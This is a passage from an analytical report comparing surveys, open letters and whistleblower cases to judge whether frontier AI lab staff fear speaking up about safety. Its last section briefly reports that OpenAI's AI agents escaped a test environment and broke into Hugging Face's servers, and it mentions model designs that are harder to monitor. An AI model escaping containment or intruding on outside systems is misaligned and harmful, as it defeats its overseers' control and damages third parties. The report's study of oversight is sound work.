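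The engineers also had different worries. According to the University of Manchester, they mentioned inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions and systems that are hard to explain. An engineer at a bank who suspects a loan model is unfair can compare its decisions for different groups of applicants, but a researcher who suspects a model might one day evade control has no comparable test. This could explain why the Manchester researchers concluded that engineers mostly know the right thing to do, while AIWI's insiders weren't sure. The fifth cause on the list, the lack of training for ethical judgements, is closer to what AIWI heard.

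Vlasceanu argued that the conditions in which engineers work have to change, and that more training for individual engineers would not be enough. The study partly supports her, since people who already recognise a harm don't need training to recognise it. But it didn't compare companies that changed their incentives with companies that didn't. The team plans to test the findings in a larger survey of a broader group of engineers.

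*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study of AI practitioners and bias, points to another reason for silence. Several participants were exhausted from raising fairness concerns that colleagues repeatedly dismissed as impractical or unprofitable. One compared it to "talking about values in a space that only measures output". Someone this tired may stop reporting without ever fearing retaliation, and a survey that covers only fear would miss them.

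Fear was more prominent in earlier research. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that people who promote AI ethics inside technology companies took "great personal risk" in raising problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked a wider group of software engineers what they felt able to do about their concerns. Apart from AIWI's work, no interview study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have recruited specifically from frontier labs.

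### Which themes recur

The table compares what the different interviewers heard.

| Theme | Who heard it | How well it applies to frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or delivery takes priority over safety or ethics | Gladstone, Vlasceanu and colleagues, *Beyond the Algorithm* | Gladstone heard it from lab staff, the others from engineers and practitioners elsewhere or at unnamed employers |
| Speaking up has a personal cost | Gladstone, AIWI, the Manchester team, Ali and colleagues | Two of the four spoke to lab staff, but the costs differ |
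| It is hard to judge whether a worry is serious | AIWI, with partial support from the Manchester team | Direct evidence only from AIWI, though Labenz had the same difficulty |
| The company would fix glaring faults | AIWI | One source |
| Regulators and lawyers would not understand | AIWI | One source |
| People escalate without seeing themselves as whistleblowers | AIWI | One source, partly from past whistleblowers |
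| Repeated dismissal wears people down | *Beyond the Algorithm* | Not known to apply |

The claim with the broadest support is that employees expect speaking up to harm them personally, but the interviewers heard about different kinds of harm. Gladstone's contacts expected to lose influence if they went public, Koch described worse reviews after internal reports, and Vlasceanu spoke only of professional harm. These accounts provide no basis for saying that most lab staff expect to be fired.

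Gladstone and AIWI may also have talked to some of the same people. Both found insiders at least partly through personal contacts, they worked at around the same time, and probably few lab employees were willing to discuss such things with an outsider. Neither has published a list of interviewees, for good reason, so readers can't check for overlap. The Manchester team is less likely to have interviewed those people, so its similar findings are better independent confirmation that AI engineers in general suffer for raising concerns. Those findings are weaker evidence about frontier labs, because the participants may not have worked at one.

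The sources disagree most over whether companies fix serious faults. AIWI's insiders generally expected them to, while some of Gladstone's contacts described labs that put speed ahead of safety. Timing could explain part of this, since Gladstone finished its work in February 2024 and Koch was speaking 18 months later. The two groups may also have had different faults in mind. AIWI's insiders were less confident about problems that are a matter of judgement, such as whether a lab could contain a system that doesn't exist yet. Poor cybersecurity is harder to explain this way. If many technical staff really did think that a capable attacker could steal their lab's models, they were describing a glaring fault that their companies had not fixed.

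## Surveys of tech workers and other employees as baselines

If some lab staff expect a worse performance review for raising a concern, the cause may be specific to the labs, or managers everywhere may dislike bad news. Surveys of wider workforces can help separate these explanations, and most are larger and better documented than the lab polls. But they work as baselines only if their questions and respondents are similar to those in the lab polls, and many of the best-known figures don't meet that condition.

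### Tech workers

*People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports a survey of 1,010 UK tech workers. The polling firm Ipsos MORI ran it online for Doteveryone, a think tank that promoted responsible technology. Of those surveyed, 28% said they had experienced a decision at work about a technology that they felt could harm people or society, rising to 59% among those working in AI.

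The question was broad and didn't specify a time period. Respondents worried about addictive products, job losses from automation, declining human contact, poor security and products that went on sale without proper testing. An engineer who thought her company's app sent too many notifications would be counted the same way as Mara, whose safety tests were rushed. Hardly any of the AI workers surveyed in 2019 can have built anything like today's frontier models, so the 59% is a historical figure. It still suggests that people in AI were already about twice as likely as other tech workers to have seen a decision that troubled them.

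Of the 287 people who had experienced such a decision, 51% raised it with colleagues, 47% with a manager or human resources, and 29% with an outside body. Only 10% did nothing. Eighteen percent left the company as a result, compared with 27% among those working in AI. Miller and Coldicutt don't say how many AI workers took part. If there were 100, then 59 had experienced such a decision and 16 of them left. With so few people, the true share of leavers could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 38%, so the difference from the overall 18% could be due to chance. But the difference in how many had experienced such a decision, 59% in AI against 28% overall, would be too large to be due to chance.

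Among those who reported a concern, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily, rising to 93% among those working in AI. Whistleblowing campaigners usually describe worse outcomes. The survey may overstate satisfaction, because people whose complaints went badly may have left the industry and so not been surveyed. Doteveryone also published no figure for retaliation, which can happen even when a concern is resolved, as when a manager fixes the product but gives the person who complained a lower performance rating.

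IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a successor survey by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The research firm RIWI surveyed 421 developers for it in 2024, and over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. IT Brew adds that most engineers would turn a blind eye if their job put them in a compromising position. This seems to contradict Doteveryone's 10%, but that survey's respondents were recalling real events, and talking to a colleague counted as acting. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) asked 217 software practitioners about ethical concerns and who raises them. Neither study seems to have focused on frontier labs.

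In 2022, Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them to explore why some engineers get the changes they want and others don't, which these percentages don't explain. They recruited people through Twitter, message boards, the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow and a developer meetup. The researchers said their results could not show how common any concern was, because people with concerns had the most reason to answer.

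The scope of a concern made a large difference. When one engineer noticed a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated and found a data-entry error. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the business itself but saw no point in saying so, because the founders would just let him leave. A lab employee who wants another week of testing is more like the first engineer, and one who thinks nobody should build the next model is more like the second. A survey question about "safety concerns" would combine both kinds of concern.

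Engineers also needed bargaining power. One engineer on a hospital software project refused to endanger patients by rushing out an update. He told a manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. A consultant worried that a rounding error would deny people insurance, but the client dismissed his solution, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Savings, helpful parents and having no dependants made it easier to act. Immigration status could make it harder. One interviewee explained that Indians on the H-1B, a US work visa tied to a job, often have to find a new employer very quickly or leave the country.

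Employers could also threaten an employee's future career. A director in the aid sector told an interviewee that he couldn't fire him, but that the sector was small and his career there was "pretty much over". The frontier AI industry is small too, so a similar threat might work there. Some respondents found it harder to object when their boss was friendly, which may be Mara's problem, since she likes her chief executive.

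A few engineers quietly resisted. One, whose employer wanted to get past spam filters, deliberately did the job badly. A survey with only the options "reported" and "did not report" would not distinguish this kind of resistance from doing nothing.

### Who counts in a retaliation rate

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organisation that studies workplace ethics, runs the Global Business Ethics Survey. Its 2023 edition covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries, according to Jaeger's article on the legal site JD Supra. BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* (2026) reports that 46% of whistleblowers in the survey experienced retaliation.

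That figure is a share of the people who reported misconduct. It excludes those who kept quiet, since their employers had no report to punish. But people are more likely to report when they think it is safe, so the figure may understate how often those who kept quiet would have faced retaliation if they had reported.

The retaliation rate can also change when managers' behaviour doesn't. ECI announced in 2018 that a record 69% of US employees who saw misconduct had reported it, and that retaliation had doubled in two years (reprinted in Corporate Compliance Insights, *Global Workplace Survey*, 2018). Managers may have become more vindictive, but retaliation could also have risen because the extra reporters were more junior or had weaker evidence.

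Differences between countries are just as hard to interpret. In PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*, another copy of the release, India had both the highest reporting rate (82%) and the highest retaliation rate (74%), while China had the lowest retaliation rate (29%). The share who had seen misconduct ranged from 15% in Japan to 48% in Indonesia. People in different countries may disagree about what counts as misconduct or retaliation, so a global average is a poor baseline for companies based mainly in California.

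More recent data suggest that fewer witnesses report misconduct. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, found that half of those who witnessed misconduct did not report it.

NAVEX, which sells systems for receiving and managing workplace complaints, counts reports instead of asking employees about them. *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record. At that rate, a lab with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 a year, but few would concern dangerous models. The most common specific subjects were incivility, health and safety, and discrimination. No comparable figures for AI labs seem to be public.

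If a lab published its figures, they would depend on which reporting channels it counted. Organisations that recorded emails and conversations as well as hotline and web reports had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, against 1.06 for those that recorded only hotline and web reports. NAVEX also excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports in a year, which removes small companies with low reporting rates. A lab with 500 staff would need at least two reports per 100 employees to be included.

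Employers substantiated only 16% of the retaliation complaints in NAVEX's data, compared with a median of 44% for reports in general. This is consistent with ECI's 46%, because ECI counts reporters who say they suffered retaliation, whereas NAVEX counts formal complaints that the employer investigated and accepted. Some complainants will have been wrong about the employer's motive, and others will have been right but unable to prove it.

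### Federal employees

The strongest surveys of whistleblowing cover US federal employees, because the government has a list of them. For the survey in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the board, an independent agency that hears federal employees' appeals, drew a random sample of 71,970 people from personnel records in 2010. About 42,000 of them (58%) answered, and their answers narrow down step by step:

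- 11.1% of respondents had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous 12 months.
- 65% of those witnesses told someone.
- 42.5% of those who told someone said that others had identified them as the source.
- About 36% of those identified said that management had threatened or carried out a reprisal.

"Told someone" is a weak measure of reporting because it includes telling relatives and co-workers. Only a third of witnesses told their immediate supervisor, 5% told their agency's inspector general (who investigates waste and fraud), and fewer than 1% told the press.

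By the last step only about 400 people remained, or roughly 1% of all respondents. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports, from the same 2010 survey, that 8.1% of employees who felt able to judge had experienced or observed retaliation against a whistleblower in the previous two years. The survey therefore produced retaliation rates of 1%, 8% and 36%, all of them correct. Someone could make a lab look better by comparing its rate among all staff with the 36%, or worse by comparing its rate among reporters with the 1%.

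The figure rose from 8.1% to 14.3% in 2016 and fell to 6.5% in 2021. Over the same period, the response rate dropped from 58% to 39% and then to 33%, so the years are not perfectly comparable. The board also warned that the pandemic may have affected the 2021 answers. People working from home have fewer chances to see how a manager treats a colleague.

The Merit Systems Protection Board knows much more about its sample than anyone polling AI lab employees does. Its *2021 Merit Principles Survey Design and Methodology* (2025) explains that the board chose 99,998 people from staff lists supplied by agencies and sent each a personal link. These links keep out impostors but could also identify employees, who therefore have to trust the board's promise of confidentiality. The board weighted the answers by agency, supervisory status and age, but this doesn't correct for the effect of fear on responses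 within those groups.

Most of the reprisals in the 2010 survey did not involve dismissal. Of the roughly 400 people affected, 64% said that co-workers or managers had shunned them, 50% had received a poor appraisal, 46% had been given less desirable or important duties, and 9% said they had lost their job. The board found the last figure odd, since people who had lost their job would not be on the staff list unless they had returned, so the survey must miss most dismissals. With that caveat, the pattern resembles the "subtle, indirect consequences" that one of AIWI's insiders predicted.

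### Fear and futility

The Merit Systems Protection Board also asked all respondents in 2010, whether or not they had ever seen wrongdoing, to imagine discovering a danger, fraud or waste the next day. They then rated how far various considerations would affect their decision to report it. These are the shares who answered "to some extent" or "to a great extent":

- having sufficient proof: 74%
- whether the problem was serious enough: 58%
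- a belief that nothing would be done: 54%
- damage to relationships with co-workers: 41%
- retaliation of a kind not on the list: 39%
- suspension, demotion or dismissal: 37%

The board concluded that whether the agency would act mattered more to employees than any fear of an unpleasant consequence. That is true of each fear individually, but the board had divided fear into about ten items, including appraisals, promotions, awards and training. An employee who feared only a bad appraisal would be counted separately from one who feared only a lost promotion. At least 41% must have had one or more of these fears, and the share could easily be above 54%.

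Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that fear and futility matter about equally. When the board asked what would encourage people to report, 59% called protection from reprisal "very important" and 57% said the same of knowing that something would be done. The board's chart makes action look more important than protection, at 90% to 62%, because it also counts "somewhat important" answers.

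The 62% looks like a misprint. According to the appendix, only 2.5% called protection "somewhat important", but the answers to that question add up to just 77%, while those to the other questions add up to about 100%. The board probably dropped a digit from 25.5%, which would bring the total to about 100% and raise the share who thought protection important to 85%, close to the 90% for action.

Fear also appears more prominent in surveys limited to people who expect to stay silent. The law firm Outten & Golden cites a 2025 report, apparently Ethisphere's, in which 59% of those who would not report misconduct gave fear of retaliation as a reason. The board's 37% and 39% are shares of all respondents, including those who would report despite their fear.

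Fear and futility need different remedies. Legal protection might reassure Mara, but her colleague, who thinks reporting is pointless, might speak up if his company told staff what it had changed because of earlier reports. Neither remedy would help someone who lacks proof, the most common worry on the board's list. The board suggested that managers make clear they want to hear reasonable suspicions, not just proven cases.

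### When the staff list disappears

Federal surveys have recently lost much of their advantage as baselines. The government's annual survey, which about 500,000 people answered, asked whether employees could disclose a suspected violation of law "without fear of reprisal". In 2024, 71.9% agreed, according to *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management cancelled the survey in August 2025, so the Partnership for Public Service (2026), a nonprofit, ran its own. In that survey, 22.5% of respondents were confident they could report a violation without retribution.

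The two samples are very different. About 11,000 people answered the new survey in November and December 2025, and the Office of Personnel Management questioned its data, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. Forrester's *Will The New Federal Government Employee Survey Meet Agency Needs?* notes that the link was public and that unions helped run the survey. AIWI's first poll also used an open call.

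Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall. It would do so only if employees who lacked confidence were almost nine times as likely to answer as those who had it. If they were three times as likely, the true share who felt confident would be about 47%, still far below 71.9%.

The official version of the question has a neutral option, so the 77.5% outside the 22.5% figure were not necessarily afraid. At FHFA, the US housing finance regulator, 68% agreed with the statement in one official survey, 16% disagreed and 16% were neutral. The choice of year also matters when comparing a lab with federal employees, because a lab where half the staff felt safe would look bad beside the 2024 figure and good beside the 2025 figure.

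### Comparing the results with the lab polls

| Source | Population | Recruitment | Question | Result and denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Coldicutt | UK tech workers, 2019 | Online survey by job role | Did they leave over a potentially harmful decision? | 18% of the 287 who had experienced one |
| Widder and colleagues | Software engineers, 2022 | Open invitation | What ethical concerns had they had? | No estimate for engineers in general |
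| ECI, as reported by BriefGlance | Employees in 42 countries, 2023 | Multinational survey | Did they suffer retaliation? | 46% of whistleblowers |
| Ethisphere | Employees of 98 companies | Survey of company staff | Did they report misconduct they saw? | Half of witnesses did not |
| NAVEX | 4,052 organisations, 2025 | Customers with at least ten reports | Did the employer substantiate a retaliation complaint? | 16% of such complaints |
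| Merit Systems Protection Board | Federal employees, 2010 | Random sample from staff records | Did management threaten or carry out a reprisal? | About 36% of identified reporters |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Federal employees, 2010 | Random sample from staff records | Could they disclose wrongdoing without making life harder? | 29% of all respondents disagreed |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Federal employees, 2021 | Random sample from staff lists | Had they experienced or seen retaliation against a whistleblower? | 6.5% of those able to judge |
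| Partnership for Public Service | Federal employees, 2025 | Public link | Could they report a violation without retribution? | 22.5% of respondents were confident |
| AIWI's first poll | Frontier lab insiders, 2025 | Links and an open call | Did they know of their company's policy and where to find it? | 55% of an unpublished number did not |

Expected retaliation would be the most useful measure to compare, but AIWI has published no percentage for it. The baselines for other workers are close to one another. In 2010, 29% of federal employees disagreed that they could disclose wrongdoing without making their lives harder. In a survey that BriefGlance reported in May 2026, 33% of US workers feared retaliation for reporting misconduct. Three in ten employees in WRITER's survey felt unsafe reporting harmful AI behaviour. The questions differ, so some of the agreement may be coincidence. Still,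 if a future poll found that 30% of lab staff expected retaliation, it would be only weak evidence that fear of retaliation is unusually common at labs. The Future of Life Institute's standard, that at least 70% of staff should feel able to raise safety concerns without fear, is close to the federal government's 2024 result.

Training is a fairer basis for comparison. Koch said the "vast majority" of AIWI's respondents had received no training on whistleblowing. Among federal employees in 2010, 24% disagreed that their agency had educated them about their rights. In 1992, before a law required such training, 79% said their agency had not informed them. Lab staff in mid-2025 therefore look more like federal employees in 1992 than in 2010. The surveys differ in wording and recruitment, but selection bias would have to be extreme to explain a gap this large. The federal figures also suggest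 that awareness can improve a good deal once employers must provide training.

Self-doubt is common in both groups. Roughly half of AIWI's respondents had low confidence in their ability to assess risks, and most federal employees said they would worry about whether they had proof and whether the problem was serious. The percentages come from different questions, so they can't show which group is less sure of itself. But the federal employees' answers suggest that lab staff would probably hesitate over weak evidence even if AI were easier to understand.

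The federal baseline is weakest on safety concerns, which matter most at a lab. When witnesses named the most serious problem they had seen, 39% chose waste from a badly managed programme and only 4.6% chose a danger to public health or safety, roughly 200 people in a survey of 42,000. Those people may have faced retaliation at a higher or lower rate than people who complained about waste.

Other comparisons fail because the denominators don't match. Movchan's finding that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet can't be compared with the board's 35% for federal employees. Movchan counted any silence in a meeting, whereas the board's figure is the share of witnesses who told no one about something they had seen in the past year.

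The 57–67% retaliation rate in the case studies for an AI whistleblower office isn't comparable with ECI's 46% or the board's 36% either, because retaliation is often what makes a case public.

Federal employees' confidence in government is also a poor baseline because, as the board acknowledged, they may be inclined to trust other civil servants. They trusted federal watchdogs more than Congress or the press, while AIWI's respondents unanimously doubted that government would understand or act on a report.

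The lab polls also lack a figure comparable to Doteveryone's for people who left. Doteveryone surveyed a whole industry, so it could find people who had quit one company and joined another. AIWI's 2026 poll excludes former employees.

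## What letters, disclosures and dismissals show

AIWI has not yet published a figure for how many insiders say they would report a danger. Most people who say this in a survey have never had to do it, so what insiders have actually done gives some idea of how far to trust such a figure.

### Saying and doing

In a 2005 meta-analysis, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled the results of earlier whistleblowing studies, combining 193 correlations from 26 samples that covered 18,781 people. They found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people intended to blow the whistle than to whether they actually did. Retaliation seemed to depend mainly on the workplace.

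One likely reason for the gap is that hypothetical questions produce more consistent answers. A respondent rates the threat of retaliation and her own willingness to report within a few minutes, on the same form, while imagining the same event. Real problems differ in how serious they are, how much proof there is and who else knows, so any one factor explains less of whether people report. A poll might therefore find that frightened lab staff are much less willing to report than their colleagues, even if their actual behaviour would differ fairly little.

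Pollsters can't use the meta-analysis to estimate how many people who say they would report a problem actually do, because a correlation only shows whether people who say they are more willing also report more often. Suppose 80% of a lab's staff said they would report a failed safety test, but only the most willing 40% of staff did so when one happened. The correlation would be high even though half of those who said they would report had not.

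### Letters that cost different amounts to sign

Signing a letter is a real act, but the risk depends on what the letter says, how many others sign and whether management approves.

In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", described in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise the companies, to create an anonymous route to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Some of the 13 signatories still worked at OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind, although The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* described the 13 as former OpenAI employees.

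Seven of the 13 signatories (54%) gave their names, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative lists. Six of the eight former employees did so, but only one of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four current employees, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously, as did two former OpenAI employees. One would expect this pattern if current staff feared retaliation, and some of the signatories wrote that they did. But the group is so small that one or two different decisions would have changed the pattern.

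The signatories made few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the group, in the press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories said so little. If so, even people willing to sign a public protest were unwilling to break those agreements, as a whistleblower may have to.

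Some people who signed by name stayed in the industry. Nanda still worked at Google in July 2026, and a Daniel M Ziegler, apparently the former OpenAI researcher who signed in 2024, was at Anthropic. Neither was then at OpenAI, which had attracted most of the criticism.

Both men appear on the much longer list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools to "deliberately pace" that progress. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, disclosed nothing confidential and accused no company of wrongdoing.

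The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, when the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of these, 867 (76%) gave their names and 267 did not. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The share who gave their names may have changed as more people signed.

Senior management plainly tolerated this letter. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, so Mara could have signed a letter like this and still been afraid to tell the board that her team had cut its tests short.

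More oddly, almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. Some may have signed before they knew what management thought. Others may have wanted to avoid abuse online, or worried that a future employer would dislike the idea. Signing a letter anonymously therefore isn't a reliable sign that someone fears their current employer.

The number of signatories is also less impressive as a share of staff. The post by thezvi includes a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatories at each company by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

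- Anthropic: 546 of 5,567, or 9.8%
- OpenAI: 350 of 10,473, or 3.3%
- Google and DeepMind: 199 of 10,219, or 1.9%

The Google figure is particularly uncertain because the list includes people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Anthropic's share may be higher because its chief executive had signed, or because more of its employees agreed with the letter or received the link, so it doesn't show that its staff are less afraid. People who disagreed with the letter or never heard of it also didn't sign, so a missing signature doesn't show fear.

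Signing with many others also protects employees. If OpenAI had randomly chosen two of the 330 employees on the first day's list to punish as a warning to others, each would have faced a risk of about 0.6%. An employee who reports her own team's rushed safety tests lacks this protection. Reporting anonymously would hardly help if she is the only person who could have known about them, as may be the case.

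Employees acting together will sometimes confront the people who run their company. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, some 700 employees, nearly 90% of the company, signed a letter telling the board members to resign or face a mass departure, according to Fortune (2023). The letter called the board incapable of overseeing OpenAI, which is harsher than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*. But the employees were defending a popular chief executive, and the board could not dismiss 700 people without destroying the company. Not signing also becomes conspicuous once almost everyone else has signed, so some of the 700 may have been going along with their colleagues.

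In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London objected to a broad promise not to criticise the company. The Washington Post reported that most had signed it when they joined, according to InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes the problem as a nondisclosure agreement, but a ban on criticism is different because it can cover an opinion that reveals no secret.

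One employee told the Post that the public had a right to know about the technology's potential harms. Two others said dozens of colleagues had debated the clause in a discussion group, where some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Another said management aimed to intimidate staff. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause in court. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports the company's reply that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed new employees' contracts. The researchers wanted it to change the old contracts as well.

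No open letter or list of signatories from this dispute seems to be public, so we can't calculate what share signed by name. InternetUA quotes the employees only anonymously, whereas many Google employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name in July. They may not be the same people, but the difference makes sense if staff are comfortable discussing the dangers of AI in general and much less comfortable criticising Google.

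| Act | People involved | Target | Gave their names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to OpenAI's board, 2023 | About 700 | The signatories' own board | No count found |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 | AI companies, including the signatories' current or former employers | 7 (54%) |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | None; a request to the US government | 867 (76%) |
| DeepMind contract dispute, 2026 | Dozens in a discussion group | Their own employer's contracts | None of those quoted |

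Individuals can also move from acts that require little sacrifice to acts that require more. The July list includes a Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, presumably the researcher who forfeited his unvested stock when he publicly resigned in September. His signature would not have distinguished him from hundreds of colleagues who stayed.

### Collections of whistleblower cases

Whistleblower cases are closer than letters to the decision surveys ask about, which is whether to raise a safety concern. For its 2026 collection, the AI Whistleblower Initiative reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involved named whistleblowers, and in the other 16 insiders spoke anonymously to journalists.

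The named cases are mostly about large technology companies rather than frontier labs. Apart from Kokotajlo and his fellow signatories, whom AIWI treats as one case, they are:

- Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents about harm from Facebook's products
- Jack Poulson, who resigned over a censored search engine that Google was building for China
- Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla
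- Shane Jones, who complained that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures
- Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out in a dispute over her research on AI risks

Three of the six afterwards founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company he or she complained about. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. AIWI found that the company changed something in every named case. That may encourage other insiders, but people who spoke up and achieved nothing are less likely to become well known.

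The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. In one, OpenAI insiders said that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. A single case can include many people. In one, more than 30 current and former xAI data labelers reported that the company's Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children.

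AIWI concluded that anonymous reporting was "far outpacing" public disclosure. It may be right, but more anonymous stories could mean that insiders have become more willing to talk, more afraid to give their names, or more interesting to journalists. The collection also includes cases that aren't about hidden dangers, such as one on OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which had closed no data-centre deals six months after it was announced.

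AIWI also wrote that in each anonymous case, internal channels did not exist, were inadequate or were part of the problem. Outsiders can't easily verify that, because AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate the accounts. An insider who speaks only to a journalist may also never have tried the hotline.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* takes a more systematic approach, examining 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and news reports to work out what had encouraged the person to speak and what had held them back.

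They often couldn't tell, so they gave ranges. The lower figure assumes that an obstacle was absent in every unclear case and the upper figure that it was present:

| Obstacle | Present | Absent | Unclear | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |

Fear and futility were each present in about 70% of the cases the researchers could judge. Those cases may not be typical, since a biographer or reporter is more likely to mention fear than its absence. The two obstacles were also about equally common in the federal survey from 2010. The evidence here comes from people who actually reported something rather than people imagining that they had.

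The 30 whistleblowers' careers suffered in 43–57% of cases and benefited in 17–30%. Half of them first reported to someone outside the organisation, a larger share than Koch's figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggest. By their last report, at least 83% had reported to someone outside.

Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity, but sources who stay anonymous seldom end up on a list of famous whistleblowers, and the researchers thought their sample under-represented them. The low share therefore doesn't show that anonymity is unimportant to whistleblowers. About 73% of AIWI's cases are anonymous, but mainly because AIWI searched the press for anonymous disclosures.

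Neither collection includes people who saw something and stayed silent, so neither can show how much fear deters reporting. In each of two hypothetical industries, 100 employees witness the same kind of wrongdoing and 20 report it, ten who are afraid and ten who are not. In the first industry, 80 of the 100 employees are afraid, so fear cuts the chance of reporting from 50% (10 of 20) to 12.5% (10 of 80). In the second, 50 are afraid, and fear makes no difference because 20% of each group report. Someone who studied only the whistleblowers could not tell the two industries apart, because half of the whistleblowers were afraid in both.

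The researchers behind the 30 cases knew about this problem and collected what they could about colleagues who had known of the wrongdoing and kept quiet, but found the information too sparse and imprecise to publish separately. A survey can reach people who kept quiet if they trust it enough to answer, which is the best reason to keep trying to run good ones.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

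OpenAI said an internal inquiry had confirmed that the three dismissed researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, after the researchers published a letter in their defence, OpenAI said they had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

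The researchers gave a different explanation for each dismissal in their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They wrote that Korbak had followed the policies that existed during the investigation and that close contact with METR was necessary. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job.

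Balesni had been negotiating with other companies to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Koch and his co-authors write that Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

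Wang's case involved an executive's inbox, which she could access for recruiting. When she no longer needed this access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

All three denied working with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs and denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They told NPR that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denied this.

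Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers acknowledged that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak could have followed his team's customs and still broken a written rule, or a rule that OpenAI wrote or clarified later. The public record doesn't seem to show which policies OpenAI thought the three had broken, when those policies took effect, whether it had warned them beforehand or whether it had dismissed other employees for similar conduct. The company's explanation would look stronger if it had warned them, and weaker if colleagues had shared the same sort of material with METR and kept their jobs.

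Each side also has reasons to leave things out. The researchers have reputations to protect, and their letter is their own summary of the evidence. OpenAI may be avoiding detail because of confidentiality or a possible lawsuit, but saying little also helps it if the evidence is weak.

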